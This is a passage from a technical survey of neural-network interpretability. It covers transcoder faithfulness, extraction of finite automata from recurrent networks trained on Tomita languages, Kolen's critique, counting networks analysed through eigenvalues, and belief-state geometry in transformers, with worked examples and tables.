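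The transcoders in circuit tracing are surrogates too, but each replaces a component inside the model instead of the whole. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. Copying each step should make a different mechanism less likely than copying only the final answer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) found that a different mechanism is still possible. Its toy model calculated the absolute value of each number in its input, using one unit for positive values and another for negative ones. Olah trained a transcoder on the model's behaviour, using data in which 5 per cent of the examples were the same input, with 1 for its first three values and 0 for the rest.

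The transcoder learned a separate feature, absent from the original model, that recognized this input as a whole and produced the correct output. Training favours transcoders with few active features, so it favours one memorized feature over three general ones. Olah largely removed the feature by also training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He describes the work as very preliminary, and matching these responses in a large model may be harder.

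Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers, making it easier for the surrogate to skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment with a small model built to compute a logical function in two steps. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but computed the final result from the inputs in one step. The usual penalty on active features encouraged this shortcut. In real language models, where nobody knows the true steps, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. If two accounts are incompatible, at least one is wrong, even if both transcoders match the model's outputs well.

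## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time, so a finite automaton describes it more naturally than a decision tree or a list of rules. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already found that the hidden states of a small SRN could cluster by the nodes of a grammar, but a cluster tree doesn't show which group follows which. Researchers who extract automata treat each region of the network's hidden space as one state and also record the transitions between regions.

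### The Tomita languages

Extraction methods are easiest to test on a task with a known answer. The usual choice is seven languages, each a set of strings of zeros and ones, that Masaru Tomita used in 1982 to test a program that searched for automata. An automaton accepts a string if it finishes reading the string in one of its accepting states.

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest automaton | Members among the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols |
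|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only ones | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | "10" repeated any number of times | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | No odd run of zeros anywhere after an odd run of ones | 5 | 652 |
| 4 | No more than two zeros in a row | 4 | 1,103 |
| 5 | An even number of zeros and an even number of ones | 4 | 683 |
| 6 | Numbers of zeros and ones that differ by a multiple of three | 3 | 683 |
| 7 | Zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones, where any run may be empty | 5 | 561 |

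The membership counts come from Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. The state counts include a dead state where the language needs one. Once the automaton enters that state, it rejects the string whatever symbols follow.

### Dividing the hidden space into cells

The most widely used extraction method comes from Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a second-order network, the weights multiply products of hidden and input activations:

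hᵢ(t) = σ(Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t−1) xₖ(t))

Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol has its own table of weights from the old hidden state to the new one, whereas in an SRN all symbols share one table. One hidden unit also serves as the output, and the network accepts a string if that unit's activation is above 0.5 at the end.

A companion paper by Giles, Miller and colleagues, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, sets out the extraction procedure, which works for any recurrent network that runs in discrete steps:

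1. Divide each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts. With N units, this cuts the hidden space into q^N cells.
2. Put the network in its starting hidden state. The cell that contains this state becomes the first state of the automaton.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from there and note which cell it moves to. A cell reached for the first time becomes a new state.
4. Do the same from each new cell, always starting from the hidden state that first reached it. If a move leads to a cell already visited, record the move and go no further.
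5. When no new cells appear, merge any states that lead to the same answers whatever symbols follow.

Suppose that a network has two hidden units, A and B, and that A is also the output. It starts with A at 1 and B at 0, and training has given it these rules:

- On reading 0, both units change to σ(5B − 5A − 2.5).
- On reading 1, A changes to σ(−2.5), which is 0.08, and B changes to σ(5A − 2.5).

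With q = 2, each unit is either low (below 0.5) or high, which makes four cells. The procedure visits all of them:

| State | Cell (A, B) | Activations when first reached | Accepting? | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high, low | 1.00, 0.00 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | low, low | 0.00, 0.00 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | low, high | 0.08, 0.92 | no | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | high, high | 0.85, 0.85 | yes | 2 | 3 |

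States 1 and 4 both accept, and both lead to state 2 after a 0 and to state 3 after a 1, so step 5 merges them. The resulting three-state automaton accepts "10" repeated any number of times, which is Tomita's second language.

### Choosing the number of cells

The extracted automaton can depend on q. In the companion paper, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, which they did not look at until the end. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings, and three learned to classify them all correctly. A network with six hidden units produced the same ten-state automaton at q = 2, 3 and 4, and a network with ten hidden units also produced it at q = 2. Other settings gave automata that all differed and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed correctly that the small, recurring automaton was the right one.

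They also extracted automata while a network with four hidden units was learning Tomita's fourth language. The number of states started small, rose, and then fell to four. By the end of training, it was four for every q they tried, which is a good sign that the network had formed well-separated groups of hidden states.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned the guess into a rule: raise q from 2 and keep the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. They tested the rule on another language with a ten-state automaton, training 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets. These are the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

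| Training strings | Networks | First consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles slightly overstated their result when they concluded that the first consistent automaton, which was also the smallest, always did best. The other automata did a little better with 50 training strings, although the difference was not statistically significant. With more training data, the first automaton had a very large advantage.

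### Better than the network

An extracted automaton can be more accurate than the network it describes, as the two-unit example shows. A is at 0.85 after the first "10", 0.80 after the second and 0.77 after the third. It keeps falling, and after the fourteenth it is at 0.49, so the network rejects a string that it should accept. The automaton accepts the string because step 4 uses one hidden state to represent its whole cell. Whenever the network returns to a cell, the procedure in effect moves it back to where it first entered, which removes the drift.

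Real networks drift too. In the ten-state experiment, Giles and colleagues' networks usually made errors on less than 1 per cent of the strings of up to 15 symbols, while the correct automaton made none on strings of any length. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute such failures to unstable internal states, and say that the sigmoid and the recurrent connections both contribute to the instability. Tino, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, drew diagrams showing how a region of the hidden space at first behaves like a state of the automaton, then gradually stops doing so as the same symbol is repeated.

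A finer grid with q = 100 would capture the drift, because each step of A's decline would fall in a new cell. The extracted automaton would then reject fourteen repetitions, as the network does, but it would have 28 states after merging instead of three. It would describe the network more faithfully but the language less well. Picking the smallest automaton therefore means describing the language rather than the network whenever the two differ. This may be why the other automata in Omlin and Giles's table had almost the same error rates as the networks after training on 1,000 strings, although the table does not show whether the automata and networks misclassified the same strings.

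The small automaton describes what the network would do if its hidden states never drifted. For some networks, this is exactly what the network does. Tino, Horne and colleagues cite Casey's proof that if a network reliably implements an automaton in the presence of noise, a finite number of cells is always enough to separate the states. For a network that fails on long strings, the small automaton leaves out the failures.

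### Boundaries that follow the data

A grid of equal cells takes no account of where the hidden states lie. Watrous and Kuhn recorded the hidden activations for a set of strings, made a histogram for each unit, and placed boundaries halfway between neighbouring peaks. They then used contradictions to adjust the boundaries:

- If one state led to two different states on the same symbol, they tried to merge the two.
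- If some strings ending in a state were accepted by the network and others were not, they split the state.

Watrous and Kuhn noted that if no set of boundaries removes every contradiction, the network may have no finite-state interpretation. The grid method follows only one hidden state from each cell, so it never finds a contradiction and always produces an automaton, even for a network that has no such interpretation.

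Watrous and Kuhn trained networks with three state units on Tomita's training sets, which have only about 20 strings each. For each of languages 1 and 2, two of the five networks classified all 2,047 short strings correctly. For the other languages, no network got more than 79 per cent right, probably because so few strings fit more than one possible language. When they used about 200 strings for language 4, one network learned it perfectly.

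They extracted a correct automaton from all five successful networks, though not always the smallest one. They mostly used a simpler version of the method, which treated two hidden states as the same if every unit's activation matched to within a threshold. The threshold that worked ranged from 0.1 for one network to 0.00001 for another, so it needed a good deal of adjustment.

An extracted automaton does not always reveal a network's errors, as two of the networks for language 1 show. One of the successful networks failed on a string of 100 ones because its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol. Its automaton was correct for the language and so did not show this failure. Another network wrongly rejected strings of nine and ten ones. Its automaton accepted no more than seven ones, which showed that the network had a limit, though not the right one.

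### Networks trained to keep discrete states

Omlin and Giles describe two methods that prevent drift during training instead of removing it during extraction. Das and Mozer (1994) assumed that each hidden state was a clean, discrete state blurred by inaccurate weights, and trained the network to recover the most probable clean state. The set of clean states changed as the network learned. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) fixed the permitted activations in advance. Their networks used a staircase function to classify strings, but kept the smooth sigmoid to calculate weight changes.

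Rounding A and B to 0 or 1 after every symbol would let the two-unit network accept "10" repeated any number of times. Both papers reported that discrete states improved performance on new strings, and discrete states also make extraction almost trivial. But Omlin and Giles objected that some languages might be harder for such networks to learn, a possibility neither paper had examined. As with KBANN, successful extraction from these networks is also weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

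### Jacobsson's review

Henrik Jacobsson reviewed the field in 2005 and again in his 2006 thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. In the thesis, he found that nearly all the methods shared four steps: divide the hidden space into regions, feed the network inputs and record its states and outputs, build an automaton from the recorded transitions, and minimize it. The methods differed most in the first step. He counted eight ways of dividing the space but found no study that compared them.

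Only one paper had compared extraction methods experimentally. In it, Vahed and Omlin ignored the hidden states and learned an automaton from the network's outputs for every string up to a certain length. This recovered the correct automaton more often than clustering the hidden states did. The result is awkward for anyone who extracts automata to learn about hidden states, but the test used only one random ten-state automaton. The number of strings also grows exponentially with their length, so the method would be hard to use with a larger alphabet.

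Extraction methods also differ in which inputs they feed the network. The search used by Giles and colleagues tries every symbol from every state, so the automaton has a transition for each combination. Jacobsson suspected that many of these combinations never occur in real data, especially when the network predicts structured sequences. Other researchers recorded only what the network did on real sequences, which could leave some transitions missing and others in conflict. Schellhammer and colleagues, who worked with natural language, kept the more frequent of two conflicting transitions and sent missing ones to a "rescue state".

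Jacobsson also found that no study had measured fidelity separately from accuracy. Most researchers had studied successful networks, for which the two are nearly the same, so the most interesting question about automata that outperform their networks remained largely untested.

Jacobsson argued that a good division of the hidden space should group states by what they do rather than by how close together they are. Bullinaria's misplaced words had shown the same problem with cluster trees. Jacobsson's program, CrySSMEx, begins with a coarse machine and refines it step by step. The machine's transitions can be probabilistic, so CrySSMEx can produce a usable description before it finds a deterministic one, or when none exists. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of the program to a network trained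 on a language prediction task.

All these methods produce finite-state machines, but Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that recurrent networks can also learn languages that no such machine can recognize.

### Queries, clusters and merging

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav revived the subject in 2018 with a method based on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language, and can be answered by running the network on that string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, the answer must include a string on which it fails. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer for a network, because there are infinitely many strings to check.

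Wang, Zhang, Giles and colleagues returned to second-order networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). They grouped hidden states with k-means, a clustering method in which the researcher chooses the number of groups.

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, wanted to avoid both equivalence queries and a preset number of states. They trained ordinary recurrent networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 strings for each Tomita language, until every network was completely accurate. Their extraction method then takes four steps:

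1. Generate a few hundred short strings and record the network's answer and hidden state after every symbol.
2. Build a tree with one state for each distinct beginning of a string. The tree reproduces the network's answers on these strings but can't handle new ones.
3. Merge two states if the network gives the same answer in both and the cosine between their hidden states is above 0.99. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton process longer strings.
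4. Minimize the result.

With 300 strings, the method recovered the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 every time. For language 7, it did so in three of five runs and averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy. A k-means baseline adapted from Wang and colleagues also succeeded on the first six languages, but was only 57 per cent accurate on the seventh, close to chance. Merrill and Tsilivis report that Weiss and colleagues had recovered faithful automata for all seven.

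The extracted automaton depends on the threshold for merging states, as it did on q. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered the cosine required for merging to 0.5 for language 2, they got an automaton that accepted only the empty string. Because all the networks performed perfectly, the experiment could not show whether the automata described the networks or only the languages.

Their most interesting finding was that training a network after it had reached perfect accuracy made the automaton easier to extract. For language 6, a network was completely accurate on their development set after two passes through the data, but after 20 passes they could extract the correct automaton from far fewer strings. Further training also tended to reduce the number of states left after merging. They tentatively explain this by the continued growth of the weights, which pushes activations towards their extreme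 values; with infinitely large weights, the network would be an automaton.

The two-unit network behaves in this way. If its weights increase from 5 to 8 and its biases change from −2.5 to −4, A settles at about 0.975 after each "10" and never drifts below 0.5. The same small automaton then describes the network correctly for strings of every length. Whether an automaton is an idealization or an exact description can therefore depend on how long the network trained.

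An automaton can also be turned into a program. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues converted small recurrent networks into finite state machines with whole-number states, then searched for formulas that reproduced the transitions between states and wrote them as Python code. This worked for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. A formula such as "add the new digit to the total" can be much easier to read than a diagram with a separate arrow for every case.

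### Transformers

These methods do not apply directly to transformers, which have no single hidden state carried from one step to the next. A transformer stores more information as the text gets longer, so a researcher who wants to extract an automaton must first decide what to treat as the state.

*Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a method from 2024 that treats the transformer as a black box. The method approximates the transformer's step-by-step processing with a deterministic automaton whose states can vary continuously, then converts this into an ordinary finite automaton. The conversion raises the old problem of dividing a continuous space into states. Researchers in this area know the earlier work. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites Tomita, Watrous and Kuhn, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which tests state descriptions of transformers,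 cites Weiss and colleagues and research on sparse autoencoders.

Even a perfect match would not show how the transformer gets its answers. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* also cites a 2022 result by Liu and colleagues that a transformer can simulate an automaton on a string of N symbols using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of N. The automaton itself makes N moves, one after another. For 1,000 symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, so such a transformer must combine many moves in each layer instead of passing through the states in order.

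## When a finite-state description misleads

An extracted automaton can leave out a network's drift and still describe the language correctly. But for some networks, no short list of states describes the behaviour well. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen, who also found clusters in untrained networks, gave two reasons to distrust extracted automata. Nearby hidden states can behave differently later on, and the kind of machine an observer finds can depend on how the observer divides the hidden-state space.

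### Nearby states with different futures

In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every sequence of future inputs. Most extraction methods instead group hidden states that lie close together, but nearby states may lead to different outputs when given the same later inputs.

A rule for a single number x shows why. At each step, double x and drop any whole number, so that 0.8 becomes 0.6. The output is A if x is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Two starting points only 0.001 apart give these values:

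| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First x | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Second x | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 |

The outputs agree up to step 6 and differ at step 7 because the gap doubles at every step. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the defining properties of chaos. Cells a thousand times smaller would delay the difference by about ten steps but would not prevent it.

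Kolen showed how a finite-state description can mislead, using a network with three hidden units and no external input, whose output depended only on whether the first unit was above or below zero. He started the network from 1,000 points within a radius of 0.01. The points first fell on both sides of the output boundary at step 7. By step 17 they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and by step 50 they covered the network's whole attractor, the region where its activity stays in the long run. An automaton that treats the original ball as one state can't predict a single sequence of outputs that holds for every point in it. Giles and colleagues' grid method would not reveal this problem.

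The network's weights are small whole numbers, so Kolen probably chose them himself. The example proves that recurrent networks can behave this way, but not that training often produces such networks.

### A language that depends on the observer

Kolen's other argument uses a ranking of languages by the machine needed to recognize them. A finite automaton can recognize any regular language. A context-free language may also require a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the strings of n a's followed by n b's. No finite automaton can recognize this language, because it would need a different state for each n. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive, a harder class. Checking the b's empties the stack, so no record of n remains for checking the c's.

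An observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, writes "r" if the dot is in the right half and "l" if it is in the left. A wheel that turns once every ten readings gives rrrrrlllll. One that turns once every nine gives four of one letter and five of the other. Together, wheels of every speed produce the context-free language of all strings in which a run of r's precedes a run of l's and the two lengths differ by at most one. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce strings with three runs of nearly equal length, and the language becomes context-sensitive.

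This argument has two weaknesses. First, at any fixed speed, a wheel produces at most three different strings when divided into two regions and seven when divided into three, and any finite set of strings is regular. The more complex languages appear only when the observer combines strings from wheels with an unlimited range of speeds. Second, when a network is trained to accept or reject strings, its output unit fixes the division that matters. The argument applies better to someone who divides the hidden space into regions without considering the outputs.

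### When the division is safe

Casey proved that dividing a network's state space into a finite number of regions is safe for any network that reliably implements an automaton despite noise. Kolen's chaotic network doesn't meet this condition, because noise would soon change its outputs.

Kolen also accepted that an engineer who wants only an automaton can test it and throw the network away, without caring how the network works. But he pointed out that efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed, including Angluin's. He was unimpressed by the "self-clustering" network of Zeng and colleagues because, in his view, its discrete states clustered only in the sense that those of a digital circuit do.

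### Counting without a counter

Networks trained on aⁿbⁿ show what a list of states can miss. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in a stream of such strings, with n up to 11. The timing of the first b is unpredictable, but once it appears, the network should predict the remaining b's and then the a that begins the next string.

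After two million symbols, four networks handled strings up to n = 12, and one of them reached n = 18. The others had learned only to predict that the current symbol would repeat. After another million symbols, no network could handle strings longer than those in training.

Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose activation rose or fell steadily with each a. One unit oscillated in smaller and smaller steps during the a's, and the other in larger and larger steps during the b's until the state crossed the output boundary. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They extended the range to n = 85 by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand.

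The mechanism is easier to follow with a single number d and no oscillation. Let d start at 1. Each a halves it and each b doubles it. The output unit predicts a new string when d is above 0.75. For aaabbb, the values are:

| Symbol read | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

After n a's, d is 1/2ⁿ, and exactly n doublings bring it back to 1. Wiles and Elman wrote that one could not read the current count from their network's state. In this simplified version one can, because the count is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach d.

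Oscillation makes the end of the string easier to detect. If each a multiplies d by −0.5 and each b by −2, the last three values in the table become 0.25, −0.5 and 1. The largest value before the end is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, so a wider range of thresholds will work. This may be one reason oscillating networks usually handled longer strings than networks that moved steadily in one direction.

### How precision limits the count

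Each b doubles any error in d as well as d itself. Suppose noise lowers d by 0.001 just before the first b. With n = 7, the error grows to 0.128, and d ends at 0.872, still above the threshold. With n = 8, d ends at 0.744 and the network misses the end of the string. Making the noise a thousand times smaller would raise the largest n the network can handle by only about ten.

The two rates must also match. If each b multiplied d by 1.9 instead of 2, the final value would be 0.95ⁿ, which is too low from n = 6 onwards. Counting by addition has a similar requirement. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) proves that a single linear unit can count brackets correctly only if its recurrent weight is exactly 1.

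Training may not find a precise solution even when one exists. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes LSTMs, recurrent networks with a separate memory cell, that were trained on aⁿbⁿ but failed at values of n as low as 256. An LSTM with hand-set weights was correct on every string up to n = 1,500 and provably works for any n.

Strictly speaking, any network on a real computer is a finite automaton, because the computer stores numbers with limited precision. The computer is also a finite automaton, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. A computer with four gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 2³⁵ possible states, and a list of them would explain nothing about its programs.

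### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Dynamical systems theory gives a shorter description of the counting networks. A fixed point is a hidden state that does not change when the network reads a given symbol. Near a fixed point, the network's rule is approximately linear and is described by the Jacobian, a table of how much each unit's new activation changes with each old activation. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are the factors by which the distance from the fixed point grows or shrinks along particular directions. The fixed point attracts nearby states along directions where the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1 and repels them where it is above 1. A negative eigenvalue makes the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other. In the version without oscillation, the fixed point is 0 and the eigenvalues are 0.5 for the symbol a and 2 for b.

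Wiles and colleagues credit this method to a 1999 paper by Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, and applied it to a trained network. Reading a's drew the network's state towards (0.44, 0.03), with an eigenvalue of −0.775. Reading b's pushed it away from (0.05, 0.41), with an eigenvalue of −1.36. The product of the two eigenvalues is 1.05, so each b almost exactly undid the effect of one a.

An earlier report, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), compares four networks that had trained on strings up to n = 11:

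| Longest n handled | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

Only the two networks with products close to 1 generalized beyond their training strings. Four networks are a small sample, but the eigenvalues help explain both the successes and the failures. The network that reached n = 16 also predicted the end of strings such as aabaabbb, in which a's and b's pair up like nested brackets, although it had never trained on such strings. We would expect this if each b undoes one a, wherever the b appears in the string.

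The best network that Wiles and colleagues describe reached n = 49. They estimate that describing it as an automaton would require 100 states, whereas the dynamical account requires only four eigenvectors. The automaton also would not explain why a network trained on shorter strings should handle longer ones.

The same mechanism extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ. While reading the b's, one network with two hidden units counted down the a's along one direction and counted up the b's along another, then counted the b's down as it read the c's. The matching eigenvalues were −0.725 and −1.42 for the first count, and −0.762 and −1.34 for the second. These networks need only one more pair of matched rates to handle this language, although a machine with a single stack cannot recognize it.

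Unlike a counter, a full stack has to remember the order of different items. A number can store that order in its digits. For example, adding a 7 to a stack stored as 0.35 gives 0.735. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, note that proofs showing recurrent networks can match any computer use a fractal code to simulate stacks. Such a code needs more precision as the stack grows.

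Eigenvalues also help explain why the counting solution is hard to learn. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues examined about 200 successful networks and found essentially the same oscillating solution in all of them. The weights fell into eight groups, which differed only by symmetries such as swapping the two hidden units. But only about 20 per cent of training runs succeeded on average, and 60 per cent with the best settings. To count far, one unit must have an eigenvalue just above −1 and the other just below it. A small weight change can move an eigenvalue past −1 and turn an attracting point into a repelling one. The error gradient is very uneven near this boundary, so backpropagation often makes a large change that destroys the solution.

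Researchers still use this kind of analysis. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses fixed points and Jacobian eigenvalues to study recurrent networks that classify users' requests.

### A test for regularity

Blair and Pollack devised a test of whether a network behaves like a finite automaton at all. They trained second-order networks with two hidden units on Tomita's seven small sets of strings, then analysed each network in five steps:

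1. Lay a fine grid over the hidden space and round every move to the nearest grid point.
2. Divide the points that the network can reach into those where it accepts and those where it rejects.
3. Split any region whose points move to different regions on the same symbol.
4. Repeat step 3 until no region needs splitting, and count the regions as states.
5. Repeat the analysis on a finer grid. If the number of states stays the same, the network's language is probably regular. If it grows sharply, the language is probably not regular.

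Step 3 groups hidden states by their futures, as Kolen's definition requires. These are the results when each network had first learned its training strings:

| Tomita language | States on a 200 × 200 grid | States on a 500 × 500 grid | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
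| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

With further training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became regular and gave the smallest automata. The change could be sudden. Between the 371st and 372nd passes through the data for language 4, the weights moved a distance of only 0.004, but the automaton shrank from 2,564 states to four. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 were still not regular after 10,000 passes.

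The network for language 5 appeared to be regular although its hidden states formed no obvious clusters, so a network can have a finite-state description without visible clusters. Clusters are also not sufficient evidence of learning, since Kolen's random networks had them too.

Blair and Pollack did not regard the test as a proof. More training data might also have led to regular solutions. The method is impractical for larger networks because a grid with 500 points per unit has 250,000 points for two units and about 10²⁷ for ten.

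A finite approximation can still be informative when no finite automaton describes the network's full behaviour. After a few rounds of splitting for language 2, Blair and Pollack could tell that the network rejected every string ending in 1 and accepted "10" repeated any number of times.

### Belief states in transformers

Recent work on transformers also defines states by their futures, but looks for a continuous space of them. The training data come from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. After symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

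η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Each entry of the table T(x) is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular hidden state to another.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins partway and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next and that a 0 follows it. An observer who sees 10 cannot tell whether the 0 was the fixed one or the random bit. In both cases the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the bit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25 per cent chance of being 0 in the second. These are different belief states, and a good predictor has to distinguish them to predict that later bit well.

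Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Three states are enough to generate the data, but an ideal predictor needs infinitely many because its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Linear regression on the transformer's 64-dimensional activations recovered this fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

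They also used two random bits followed by their XOR, the process from Elman's smallest experiment. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The full arrangement was visible only when they combined the activations from all layers.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer used these representations to update its beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. A transformer can't apply Bayes' rule one symbol at a time, because attention processes all the earlier positions at once. Instead, these transformers added a separate correction for each earlier symbol, and the MLP then converted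 the result into approximately the true belief state. In one case, attention fell to about 0.55 of its value with each step back in the text, matching an eigenvalue of the process's transition table.

When several independent processes run at once, a transformer can represent each one separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* combines five processes with three-dimensional states. A joint description needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but separate descriptions need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformer used about ten, arranged in nearly separate subspaces.

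A probe can find beliefs in a network's activations even when training did not put them there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a probe recovered beliefs with an R² of up to 0.925 from small transformers trained on four-state processes. But the probe did about as well on untrained transformers, and a probe given just the last four symbols did as well or better. Recent symbols largely determine the beliefs in these processes, and an untrained network still carries information about those symbols, as Kolen's did. Training did improve the recovery of transitions between states when the symbols were moderately ambiguous. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), by contrast, probes on trained models did better than probes on an untrained network or on the last eight symbols. Whether a probe's success reflects training therefore seems to depend on the process.

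Large language models can also track such processes without training on them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. Probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief part of the activations with an unrelated belief made the predictions substantially worse, which is better evidence of tracking than a probe alone. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results do not show how often models track them.

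Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows its true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape can appear when each feature covers a different kind of context, without representing a mixture of possibilities, so Levinson tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature. Five of 13 candidates passed, and only one of these also had good results in steering tests.

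Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created known states by secretly steering a language model as it wrote. The steering moved among eight settings arranged in a ring, and a new transformer learned from the text. Averaging its activations for each setting produced a neat ring, but this was partly misleading because activations just after a switch could still contain traces of the previous setting, which was always a neighbour on the ring. Plate had warned Elman about a similar problem with averaging over contexts. Jerpelea then used only text from before the first switch. The ring was no longer visible in the first two principal components, but a direct search found it in other directions, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

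## Whether these analyses decomposed the networks

Each of these methods gives a description that matches some aspect of a trained network, such as its hidden states or outputs, but a decomposition has to do more. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, write that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's component parts, their causal interactions, and the organization through which they produce the behaviour. Judging a method by this standard means asking which parts it identifies, whether they can be located in the network, and whether changing them has the predicted effect.

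### Present, used and carried by a part

The statement that a network represents grammatical number can mean three things:

- Information about number is present in the hidden state, so someone could work out the number from the activations.
- The network uses this information, so changing it would change the output.
- A distinct part carries the information, so changing that part would affect number and leave other properties alone.

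A made-up network shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. It has three hidden units and outputs the number and tense of a verb. To keep the arithmetic simple, it has no squashing function. Number is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and tense is 1 for past and −1 for present. Unit A is number plus tense, unit B is number minus tense, and unit C is a copy of number. The number output is A plus B, the tense output is A minus B, and C has no connection to either output.

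| Verb form | A | B | C | Number output (A + B) | Tense output (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, past | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Plural, present | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Singular, past | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Singular, present | −2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

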